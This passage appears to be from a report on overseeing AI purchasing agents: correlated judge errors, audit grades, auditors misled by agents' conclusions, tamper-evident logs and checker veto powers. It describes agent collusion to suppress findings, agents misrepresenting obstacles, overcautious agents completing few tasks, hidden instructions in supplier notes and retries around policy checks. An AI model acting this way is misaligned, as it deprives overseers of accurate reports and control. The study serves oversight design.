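Kohli's main test used nine judges from seven model families. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, slightly lower than in the test with paired answers. At that level of correlation, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all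 nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

These counts help to choose between a shared cause and varying difficulty as explanations. Each predicts how often all nine judges should be right together or wrong together, given only their average error rate of 32.5% and the correlation of 0.39.

| | All nine right | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| Varying difficulty | 28.8% | 4.7% |
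| Kohli's panel | 29.0% | 5.1% |

A model in which difficulty varies between items fits the data far better, though the calculation treats the nine judges as interchangeable. Kohli found that human disagreement about an item explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, so the items the judges got wrong were not simply those that people find hard. On this task, language models seem to find the same items difficult, and the steep floor in the shared-cause model does not appear. Nobody has shown whether the same holds for checkers that look for faulty payments, where a single hidden instruction might fool every copy.

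Other measurements also find that several models are worth fewer independent ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with publicly available weights were worth 3.5 independent ones, and 2.9 on a set of questions about safety. Even a unanimous verdict from the ten carries no more weight than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

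A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Checkers can make better use of this than voters can, because a company may decide that one objection is enough to hold a payment. That rule also causes more false stops, because the one objection may be mistaken.

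Buying from a different vendor does not solve the problem. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between two from different families. The three most closely correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

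*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered many more models, including 349 in one data set. It found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A brand name is therefore weak evidence of what components a product uses, which supports capping the grade when a vendor will not disclose them. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. Companies now use models newer than any in these tests, and the errors of those models may overlap more if that tendency has continued.

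Humans and simple programs may help more than another language model. Kohli estimated that ten human readers were equivalent to four to six independent ones on the same items. In the purchasing system, a short program can compare the amount on an invoice with the amount on the order. The program doesn't share a model with the payment agent, but it cannot judge whether the company needed the seals.

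### The procurement case

Ghanem applies the three scales to an agent much like the pump-seal company's. It compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, flags anything that does not match, and drafts findings. Four things can go wrong:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a mismatch;
- a supplier sends the same invoice twice with different payee details;
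- an operator rewrites the log of mismatches afterwards;
- the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

Ghanem then uses the model to estimate how often an audit would catch and report a fault that the agent missed. Three things have to go right, and Ghanem assigns a number to each.

First, the fault must leave a trace that the auditor can examine. Ordinary provider logs are enough for the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. For the rewritten log and the secret coordination, the auditor needs records that reveal later changes.

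The auditor must also notice the fault. Ghanem assumes that every party misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of these misses have a shared cause at component grade 0, 70% at grade 1, 46% at grade 2 and 5% at grade 3. The 46% comes from Kohli's panel, and the other values are assumptions. An auditor then catches 9.9% of what the agent missed at grade 0, 29.0% at grade 1, 50.9% at grade 2 and 85.9% at grade 3. The exceptions are the duplicate invoice, which a fixed program always catches, and a rewritten log, which tamper-evident records always expose.

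Finally, someone has to report the finding. Ghanem sets the chance of that at 0 for self-review, 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm and 1 for an auditor that a third party appoints.

Multiplying the three gives the results below, in per cent. The grades stand in the order of control, components and evidence.

| Arrangement | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination | Mean | Worst case |
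|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent vouches for itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 90.0 | 8.9 | 29.2 | 8.9 |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 51.6 | 55.8 | 51.6 |
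| Outside firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 77.3 |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9 | 100 | 100 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 85.9 |
| Regulator's auditor, different models, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 46.5 | 0 |
| Grade 2 throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 90.0 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 45.8 |

The second row describes a real audit team with its own AI agent, which many companies would call a proper audit. Its 5.9% is 0.6 times 9.9%, and moderate changes to those two assumptions move it anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros stay the same whatever numbers one assumes, because an auditor cannot discover that a log was rewritten by reading the rewritten version.

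A human team that does its own testing would find more than this row suggests, because Ghanem models only what the second AI agent catches and lets the humans decide whether to report it.

### An outside firm or a different model

For a buyer, the clearest comparison is between the third and fourth rows. An outside firm that uses the payment agent's model family catches and reports 29.2% of the missed faults on average and 8.9% in the worst case. An internal team with different models and records attested by protected hardware reaches 55.8% and 51.6%. Ghanem concludes that, on these numbers, different components are worth about six times as much as an outside auditor who shares the agent's components.

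The two arrangements differ in the quality of their evidence as well. The outside firm has grade 2 evidence and the internal team grade 3. This does not affect the figures, because none of the four faults needs grade 3 evidence, but it would matter if a provider might invent records. Changing one property at a time gives a clearer picture of the worst case, with tamper-evident records throughout:

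| | Same model family | Different models and a fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 5.9% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | 8.9% | 77.3% |

Using an outside auditor multiplies the result by 1.5, because Ghanem set the chances of reporting at 0.9 and 0.6. Changing the components multiplies it by 8.7, because he set the shared part of the misses at 90% and 5%. The conclusion therefore follows from four numbers he assumed, none of them based on observing auditors at work.

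The 90% figure is especially doubtful. It implies a correlation of about 0.89 between the outside firm's misses and the payment agent's. Kohli's pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of only about 0.44, though 0.89 may be right for two copies of the same model with the same prompts and tools. If the outside firm used a different model from the same family, with a correlation of 0.44, its worst case would rise from 8.9% to about 46%, close to the internal team's.

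The 5% is also uncertain. Part of it reflects the assumption that a mixture of vendors makes mistakes that are more independent than those of a single different vendor. Ghanem reports that without that benefit, the internal team's worst case falls from 51.6% to 30.6%. If the outside firm is also assumed to use a sibling model, the ranking reverses.

The chance that a team reports what it finds represents the whole problem of bought silence in Tirole's model. An internal team whose manager can bury findings may report far fewer than six in ten. In the table's worst case, the internal team does better than the outside firm until the team's chance of reporting falls to about one in ten. Below that, using a different model cannot make up for the reporting line, because too few of the model's findings are reported.

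### Does the lowest grade tell the truth?

The argument for counting only the lowest grade assumes an opponent who can choose where to attack and so needs only one weak point. A captured auditor will approve anything, a checker that shares the agent's model misses what the agent misses, and forged records can support any account of events. By this rule, an auditor who works for a regulator but runs a copy of the checked system and relies on that system's account of itself gets a 0.

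Many faults are accidental. A supplier who accidentally sends an invoice twice is not looking for the auditor's weakest point, and in such cases a better model can compensate for a somewhat timid team. Ghanem's own formula multiplies the three properties instead of taking the lowest, so the rule sometimes misleads.

Ghanem tested the lowest-grade rule on all 64 possible combinations of grades. In 70.5% of the pairs with different lowest grades, the combination with the higher one did better in the worst case. In 24.2% the two did equally well, almost always because both scored zero, and in 5.4% the combination with the higher one did worse. For example, the regulator's auditor with ordinary provider logs gets a 1 and catches nothing in the worst case, while the outside firm with the same model family gets a 0 and catches 8.9%. The internal team with different models also gets a 1, but it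 does better than a checker with grade 2 throughout, the minimum Ghanem had proposed for high-risk systems. He now calls his minimums placeholders.

Averaging the grades overstated a combination's assurance, relative to the model, in 92.2% of cases, compared with 26.6% for taking the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% of cases but understated it more often. Ghanem keeps the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest property.

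Even this comparison assumes that self-review has no value, which the forced double-check in Anthropic's shop trial suggests is too harsh. If self-review led to a report one time in five, the number of wrongly ordered pairs would rise from 62 to 134, and the average would rank the worst cases better than the lowest grade does. The grades are also only ranks, so a 2 for control is not necessarily equal to a 2 for components.

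The scores depend on the choice of faults as much as on the rule. When Ghanem added a fifth fault, in which the provider invents records before anyone can secure them, every combination below evidence grade 3 fell to zero in the worst case, and only 12 of the 64 still scored above zero. The scoring doesn't penalize false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect. The lowest grade alone leaves out too much, so an audit report should give all three grades and the auditor's measured rate of false alarms.

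### Measuring the overlap

The audit committee can also use its planted invoices to measure the correlation between two agents' misses, so the company doesn't have to infer it from the agents' components. Suppose the committee plants 500 invoices, the payment agent misses 50, and the checking agent also misses about 50. The committee then counts the invoices that both agents missed. Five shared misses would suggest that the agents' misses are unrelated, and 25 would suggest a correlation of about 0.44. A count of 45 would match what Ghanem assumes for a checker with the same components.

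Ghanem proposes a larger study of this kind, with several types of fault and panels of three or more auditors, to reveal a true floor. Until someone carries it out, his procurement figures come only from the model.

Planting faults is a workable way to test agents that miss one invoice in ten, but it cannot establish that two checkers almost never fail together, because such failures are too rare to appear in any feasible test. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They added that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace the missing test evidence.

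## What the checker is given to read

The pump-seal company's checking agent could report to the audit committee, run on a different model from the payment agent, and still get all its facts from the operating chain. Suppose the orchestrator sends it one report per order. The report on the pump seals contains the price, a statement that the buying agent compared three quotes, and the remark "no irregularities". If the buying agent got only one quote, the checking agent will not find out, because it never sees the quotes and has no reason to ask for them.

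Human reviewers of AI-written software are in a similar position, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the AI safety organisation SaferAI. An agent submits its code with its own explanation of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to accept the explanation. Over months, reviewers also come to judge what looks normal by the agents' own code and tests. The checking agent could have the same problem if it compares each price with what the company paid last year, because the buying agent accepted those earlier prices. The researchers worked from what three AI developers have published, so they identified a hazard but did not measure how often it misleads reviewers.

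### Six agents and one planted fault

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured what an auditor loses by reading agents' reports instead of the documents behind them. The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distributor intake, and shop intake. Each step had its own AI agent, which saw only what its company's server made available. The agent then filed a report stating whether it was raising an alarm, what kind of irregularity it had found, which step it suspected, and its observations in free text.

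In each faulty run, Arslan planted one fault at one of the first five steps. Some faults were quantities that contradicted earlier figures, and others were missing documents. The 480 basic cases had 96 faults at each step, so an auditor that always blamed the same step would be right 20% of the time. Each case had a matching version without a fault. All six agents in a run used the same model, either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. No agent saw another's report, so a mistaken view could reach the auditor only through the reports.

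The auditor, a different model, Qwen3-30B, had to name the step where the fault entered. For the same runs, it read either the agents' reports or the raw documents. In a third version, Arslan gave it the reports but deleted the clause that named the suspected step. The table shows how often the auditor was right.

| Agents' model | Did any agent name the true step? | From reports | From reports without the suspected step | From raw documents |
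|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The first row covers the 59.5% of GPT-4.1 Mini runs in which no agent named the true step. In about 94% of these, the auditor named a step that the agents had proposed, so its answer was wrong. An auditor that follows the agents this often cannot score above about 6%, however capable it is. The 4.1% therefore measures how rarely the auditor departed from the agents' view, and the 60.3% is the better guide to what it could work out for itself.

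Deleting one clause from the reports, while keeping the agents' observations, raised the auditor's score from 4.1% to 45.2%. The auditor now named one of the agents' wrong suspects only 3.4% of the time. It also declined to answer less often, so the higher score did not come from avoiding hard cases. The raw documents still gave a better result than the shortened reports, so the clause explains only part of the difference.

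The same deletion lowered the score by 14.7 points when an agent had named the true step. In the last row, the auditor did better with the full reports than with the raw documents, so the Claude agents' conclusions helped when they were right.

An auditor can go badly wrong by trusting agents even when they have no reason to hide a fault. GPT-4.1 Mini agents blamed the first step for 95% of the missing documents they reported. With six companies in the chain, they named the right step 6.1% of the time when the fault was their own company's and 37.2% when it was another's. This gap could suggest that they were protecting their own company, but Arslan rejected that explanation because the pattern followed the position of the fault and also appeared when one company owned all six steps.

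### False alarms and silence

Arslan also had the auditor read reports from runs without a fault, after telling it that a fault might or might not exist. The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 runs where every agent had stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs and 62.6% of the Claude runs, although there were only 281 such Claude runs.

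Arslan concludes that the auditor relays alarms more than it checks them. The false alarms support this well, but the perfect record on silent runs supports it less, because silence was the right answer every time. Testing whether the auditor can start an accusation would require faulty runs in which all six agents stayed silent. Such runs could be common with weak agents. Three of the seven cheaper models Arslan tried as possible supply-chain agents raised no alarm in 300 attempts each, all in runs with a planted fault.

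An earlier version of the auditor's instructions asserted that there was a fault, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% or 83.3% of the silent, faultless runs, depending on the agents' model. Arslan discarded those results as measuring obedience. In the faulty GPT-4.1 Mini runs, the auditor found the true step 38.2% of the time with neutral instructions and 26.0% of the time with instructions that asserted a fault.

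Arslan originally set out to test whether agents raise fewer alarms when their instructions make this a shared duty rather than a personal one, much as people in a group may each leave a problem to the others. He expected that they would, and that the gap would widen as the number of companies in the chain rose from one to three to six. He registered only the widening as his hypothesis, and it did not appear. The estimated change in the gap was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both margins of error included zero.

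However, agents with a personal duty were better at telling faulty runs from clean ones, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude, regardless of the number of companies. Arslan had not planned that comparison, and for GPT-4.1 Mini the difference depended on the most emphatic of three wordings.

### Stronger auditors and a second setting

A better auditor might resist the agents' conclusions, so Arslan repeated the deletion test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 200 runs per condition. He also ran the original test on a software delivery chain, in which six vendors handle steps such as building, testing and security scanning. The table covers only runs in which no agent had named the true step.

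| Test | Agents' model | With the suspected step | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |
| Software delivery | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8% | 54.5% |
| Software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% |

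The wrong conclusion did harm in all six cases, and only Claude Sonnet 5, reading reports from Claude agents, often overcame it. A more capable auditor is not always more independent. With the wrong conclusion removed, GPT-5 scored 28.1%, while the much smaller Qwen auditor scored 45.2% on the same kind of run.

The drop from deleting a correct conclusion varied much more. With the two stronger auditors, it was 30.0 and 17.5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini runs, but too small to distinguish from zero for Claude runs. There was no clear drop in the software setting. Arslan attributes this to the software records containing enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault without help.

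### When to withhold the agents' conclusions

Whether deletion pays depends on how often the agents are wrong. Arslan writes the net change in the auditor's accuracy as

Δ = P(wrong) · Δ_wrong + P(correct) · Δ_correct

Here P(wrong) is the share of faulty runs in which no agent names the true step, and the other two Δs are the changes in accuracy within each group. With the GPT-4.1 Mini figures, this gives 0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7, a gain of about 18.6 points. Arslan reports a smaller overall rise, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The two groups together average 31.0% before the deletion, not 26.0%, so the overall figures evidently cover a different set of runs.

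In the Claude runs, the agents were wrong 27.2% of the time, so the gain is 0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0, or about 0.7 points, which barely justifies the effort.

The break-even point is where the gain and the cost cancel out:

P(wrong) = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7) ≈ 26%

If the pump-seal company's auditor behaved like the one in the GPT-4.1 Mini runs, withholding the agents' conclusions from it would lose 9.1 points if the agents misidentified the cause of one fault in ten, and gain 7.7 points if they misidentified four in ten. The company can estimate its own figures by planting faults, provided they resemble the ones it will meet later. The formula counts all wrong answers equally, so a company that considers accusing an innocent supplier worse than naming no one would have to weight the two errors differently.

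The cases were invented, and no company used any of the systems. One person checked a sample of 40 cases and found the faults correctly labelled, but thought it debatable whether the absence of many of the missing documents mattered. Arslan devised the deletion test after the main study, but fixed the plans for the stronger auditors and the software setting before collecting those results. The wrong conclusions came from two small models, and agents built on better models may name the wrong step less often.

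### Who could have altered the record

Arslan's raw documents were reliable because the experiment's own software wrote them. A company's documents come from its staff, suppliers and agents, and someone in the operating chain may be able to change them. For the purchasing system, the four levels of Ghanem's evidence scale might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
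|---|---|---|
| 0: the agent's own account | The buying agent's note that it compared three quotes | The agent |
| 1: provider logs | A list of the agent's tool calls on the provider's server | Whoever runs the server |
| 2: signed and externally witnessed records | The same list, with a daily fingerprint that an outside firm keeps | Whoever controls the entries before the fingerprint exists |
| 3: records made in attested hardware | A list that a protected part of the processor produces | Someone who defeats the hardware |

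Developers do not assume that an agent's account at level 0 is honest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task.

Level 2 relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a record. Changing a single digit in the record produces a different fingerprint. At the end of each day, the program combines the fingerprints of all entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. It sends this fingerprint, called the root, to an outside witness. If an operations manager later changes a payment from 4,000 to 3,400, the log no longer produces the root that the witness holds. To check one entry among a thousand, an auditor needs only about ten other fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints. Digital signatures also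 tie each tool call to a particular agent.

The witness cannot detect a payment that someone invented before the program computed the fingerprints. Level 3 addresses this with hardware that runs a known program in a protected area and signs a statement about which program ran, so the machine's owner can't substitute another program without being detected. Ghanem assumes that nobody has compromised the hardware or the witness. Even then, if a warehouse clerk types 200 seals when 180 arrived, the hardware will record 200.

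Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that records which reveal tampering are still rare in agent systems. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing such a record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A person waiting for a payment wouldn't notice that delay, so speed is a poor reason to leave these records out.

### What an untampered record can leave out

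A log can be safe from tampering and still omit most of what an auditor needs. Ghanem cites measurements from a provider that checks public web pages and stores their fingerprints. The provider excluded 82 of its 3,413 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its instrument's limit. A fingerprint of such a reading would be correct, and a witness could keep it indefinitely, but it would cover only the beginning of the page.

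Ghanem therefore wants each important record to carry a statement of its scope, separate from its grade. The statement covers whether the observation finished, which population the record comes from, and what it excludes and why. For the pump-seal company's payment log, it might read: "Complete. All payments from the operations account in September. Excludes card purchases under 50, which have no invoice." A record without one may not support any conclusion beyond what it directly shows.

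Missing fields cause a different problem. Suppose the company requires approval before any payment over 5,000, but its log records only payments, not approvals. Nian and colleagues point out that the rule is then undecidable, because an auditor can't establish either compliance or a violation. More entries of the same kind would not help. If the log has a field for approvals but the field is empty for a payment, the auditor still has to find out whether nobody approved the payment or nobody recorded the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase of the work could settle that.

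Logs can also easily omit retries. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends an altered version after a person approves it. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether it was a routine message or an attempt to get around the check.

Companies have reasons not to keep complete records. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a bank logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would find the cost impractical, and that the data is held by several parties who do not share it. The scope statement at least makes the resulting gaps visible. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists the claims that outside evaluators should test inside an AI developer, the first of which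 is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses its agents internally.

### An auditor that reads the whole trace

Some faults are visible only in the combined records of several agents. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built small simulated companies in which agents served customers, reviewed incidents, handled discounts, passed on information and assigned contract reviews. In one company, five service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit, but their combined payments to each customer were capped. The agents exceeded this cap in 47 of 60 runs. A checker that read one agent's log at a time would have found nothing wrong with any payment.

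Errors also entered the records without any tampering. In the discount simulation, 25.3% of the final emails to customers misstated whether the company had approved the discount or received a request for approval. In one run, a finance manager said he was inclined to support a discount. A summary dropped the qualification, the customer database listed the request as reviewed, and the email presented the discount as approved. Such errors most often began in the database's status field, where an entry like "approved" is someone's conclusion even though it looks like a raw record.

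Ma and colleagues gave an auditor agent the full traces of 100 runs, including all messages, tool calls and results. It also got the company's policies and documents, including any that the working agents had ignored, but not the experiment's labels or scoring. For each finding, it had to identify where the fault arose and cite the steps that proved it.

The auditor found the target fault in all 44 runs that contained it. Of its 81 findings, 80 had citations that led to actual steps in the trace. When asked only for free text, the same model found 43 of the 44 faults, but only 42 of its 87 findings had usable citations. So the strict format made the findings easier to check without making the auditor much better at detecting faults. Someone still has to judge separately whether the cited steps prove the accusation.

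The perfect score needs some caution because the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also judged some of the experiment's runs, so auditor and judge may have had the same blind spots. DeepSeek V4 Pro also found all 44, which is reassuring, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18 with the same traces and format.

The auditor also reported findings in 33 of the 56 runs without the target fault. Ma and colleagues do not count these as false alarms, because the auditor was free to report other problems. When they later reran the simulations with repaired controls, new audits produced 30 findings beyond the target faults. They classed 28 as related risks or operational failures and two as leads. This makes it likely that some of the findings in the 33 runs were real, but it does not give a false-alarm rate.

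Access to records helps only if the checker opens them. In another of the simulations, a reporter wrongly blamed an outside vendor for an incident, and reviewing agents could look up the evidence. They repeated the false accusation in 1.7% of runs when the reporter was an intern and in 20.0% when the reporter was a vice president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer records when the reporter was the vice president. A smaller test with 12 runs per condition suggests that the difference came from the vice president's power over the reviewer rather than the title, though the result could be chance (p = 0.07). If the result holds, a reporting line outside the operating chain would also make a checker more likely to read the evidence.

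### What outsiders can observe of frontier systems

With the most advanced models, even a complete trace of an agent's actions may not reveal why it took them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Developers typically have one advanced AI agent watch another. The monitor reads the other agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the text in which it reasons before acting (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

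*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to an agent's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Access particularly helped weak monitors of strong agents, and it also increased how much they gained from extra computing time.

This source of evidence may not last. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than expected. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) also describes this access to a model's reasoning as fragile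 and identifies technical and commercial pressures that could end it.

A developer can see more than its customers can. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent can go through the available transcripts and run code to test the evidence. The pump-seal company cannot inspect its vendor's model this way and may get only a summary of the reasoning. For the company, even the full reasoning text would be level 0 evidence about what happened, because the agent wrote it. The text may also contain the agent's view of who is at fault, which could mislead a checker as a report could.

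### Raw records first

The pump-seal company can design its checking agent's reading so that the operating chain's conclusions come last:

1. The checking agent gets its records from where they arise: quotes and invoices from the mail server, deliveries from the warehouse scanner and payments from the bank. None of them pass through the orchestrator.
2. Every evening, a program outside the operations department computes a fingerprint of the day's records and sends it to the audit firm.
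3. The program also compares the records with one another. If the bank lists 41 payments and the payment agent's log has 40, the missing one goes on a list, and the checking agent cannot clear that order.
4. The checking agent reads the records of an order without the agents' notes, reasoning or status fields. Its instructions state that there may or may not be a fault. It writes a verdict, cites the records that support it, and can no longer change that entry.
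5. Only then does it read what the agents concluded. It may write a second verdict, but it has to cite a record for any change.

In the case of the pump seals, the checking agent finds only one quote on its first reading and flags the order, because company rules require three. It then reads the note in which the buying agent claims that two other suppliers had no stock. The mail server has a reply from one of them, but no message to or from the other. In its second verdict, the checking agent can therefore accept the explanation for the first supplier and direct the audit committee to the claim about the second.

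This order of reading is an inference from Arslan's results, which compare reports with and without a conclusion but don't test showing the conclusion later. Arslan suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from its auditor and still show them to others who need them. Reading everything twice also takes more processing. Ma and colleagues gave their auditor a map of which agents, tools and documents had interacted, which reduced the text it had to process by 21.9%, and it still found all 44 target faults.

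The audit committee can test the arrangement by comparing the two verdicts. After planting faults for a few months, it can count how often the agents' conclusions changed a wrong first verdict to a right one, and how often they did the reverse. If the reverse is more common, the company can drop the fifth step.

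## What the oversight chain has the power to stop

On Thursday afternoon, the checking agent finds no trace of a message that the buying agent claims to have sent to another supplier. The payment for the pump seals is due on Friday, and it will go out on time if the checking agent can only write to the audit committee. A checking agent that could also hold the payment would give someone time to phone the supplier first.

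### Six powers

The table lists the powers that the company could give the checking agent, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | In the purchasing system | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Reads every quote, order and payment | Nothing by itself | Storage, and one more holder of confidential prices |
| Report | Tells a named person outside operations about the missing message | A repeat of the fault, if that person acts | The person's time, and this payment still goes out |
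| Delay | Holds the payment for up to a day | A loss that someone can confirm within the day | Late deliveries, even when the order was fine |
| Veto | Refuses the payment until the problem is fixed | Any payment that it recognises as faulty | Every payment waits for a verdict, and a false stop can last for weeks |
| Halt | Suspends all buying and paying | Further losses while nobody knows the cause | The production line may run out of parts |
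| Order a remedy | Tells the buying agent to cancel and use another supplier | Harm that continues after a stop | The checker now runs part of purchasing |

A company can grant a stronger power without the weaker ones. Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency brake but can't veto a scheduled stop. Similarly, a monitor could have the power to halt all payments during an obvious attack but no say over individual invoices.

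Delay and veto differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds. A delayed payment goes out after a day unless someone objects, so the delay achieves nothing if nobody reads the inbox. In the same situation, a vetoed payment is not sent and the supplier remains unpaid.

False stops are the main drawback of a veto, and they can easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose the company makes 1,000 payments a month, of which 10 are faulty. The checking agent catches nine of the faulty payments and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct ones, or about 20. About two-thirds of its objections are therefore mistaken. The veto is still worth having if a faulty payment costs the company more than about 2.2 times as much as a false stop.

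Government auditors have long known this trade-off. *The Lima Declaration* (1977), a founding document of public auditing from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, distinguishes audits before the fact from audits after it. According to the declaration, auditing beforehand can prevent damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibilities, while auditing afterwards makes it clearer who is accountable. Responsibility blurs in the same way if the checking agent approves a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, because the head of operations can point to the approval.

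### When a checker gives orders

The power to order a remedy blurs responsibility most. Suppose the checking agent tells the buying agent to cancel the order and buy from a second supplier, and the second supplier's seals leak. The checking agent now has to report on its own decision, so the audit committee needs another checker to examine the purchase.

The company can keep the checking agent from making purchasing decisions by having it state what is wrong with an order and leave the fix to the operating chain. For example, the agent can say that an order needs two more quotes under company rules, but not which supplier to buy from. The head of operations decides how to fix the order, and the checking agent then examines the revised order like any other.

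A checker that uses its veto often enough can end up making operating decisions. For example, a checking agent that refuses every supplier but one has chosen the supplier without giving an instruction, so someone should review its refusals for patterns. Restarting the system after a halt is also an operating decision, so the power to stop payments need not include the power to resume them.

### Sending work back or refusing it

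A gatekeeper can refuse an action or send it back for correction. *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two powers separately on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. One agent talked to the customer and proposed actions, and another kept a written record of what the customer wanted. A third agent reviewed only the actions that would change something outside the conversation, such as creating an order. It could approve an action, send it back, or block it if the revised version was still unsafe.

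The service agent ran on each of six small models in turn, with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer. The table gives simple averages over the six. "Correct actions" is the share of executed consequential actions that were right.

| Version | Shop: correct actions | Shop: tasks completed | Airline: correct actions | Airline: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no reviewer | 78.9% | 40.7% | 80.6% | 34.2% |
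| Reviewer can send work back | 81.9% | 55.3% | 89.9% | 45.0% |
| Reviewer can also block | 88.2% | 54.9% | 92.0% | 43.8% |

Sending work back mostly helped the agents finish their tasks, and blocking mostly kept wrong actions from going through. The reviewer accounts for only part of the gain in completion, because the single agent also lacked the written record. Yang and colleagues report the record's effect alone for four models. On those models, the record raised completion from 41.2% to 50.0% in the shop and from 35.2% to 39.3% for the airline. The power to send work back then added about five points in the shop and about seven for the airline.

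Blocks often came after a wrong action. This happened in 93.9% of the shop runs with a block and 71.1% of the airline runs with one. These blocks may have prevented another mistake, but they did not undo the earlier one.

Stricter instructions made the reviewer block more. In the shop, this steadily raised the share of correct actions and reduced the number of completed tasks. For the airline, the strictest reviewer also led to the highest share of correct actions, but a moderate one led to the most completed tasks. An agent can be very accurate by doing very little. When GPT-5.1 worked alone in the shop and declined to act whenever it was unsure, 96.5% of its actions were correct, but it completed only 25.4% of its tasks. Without that caution, it completed 60.8%.

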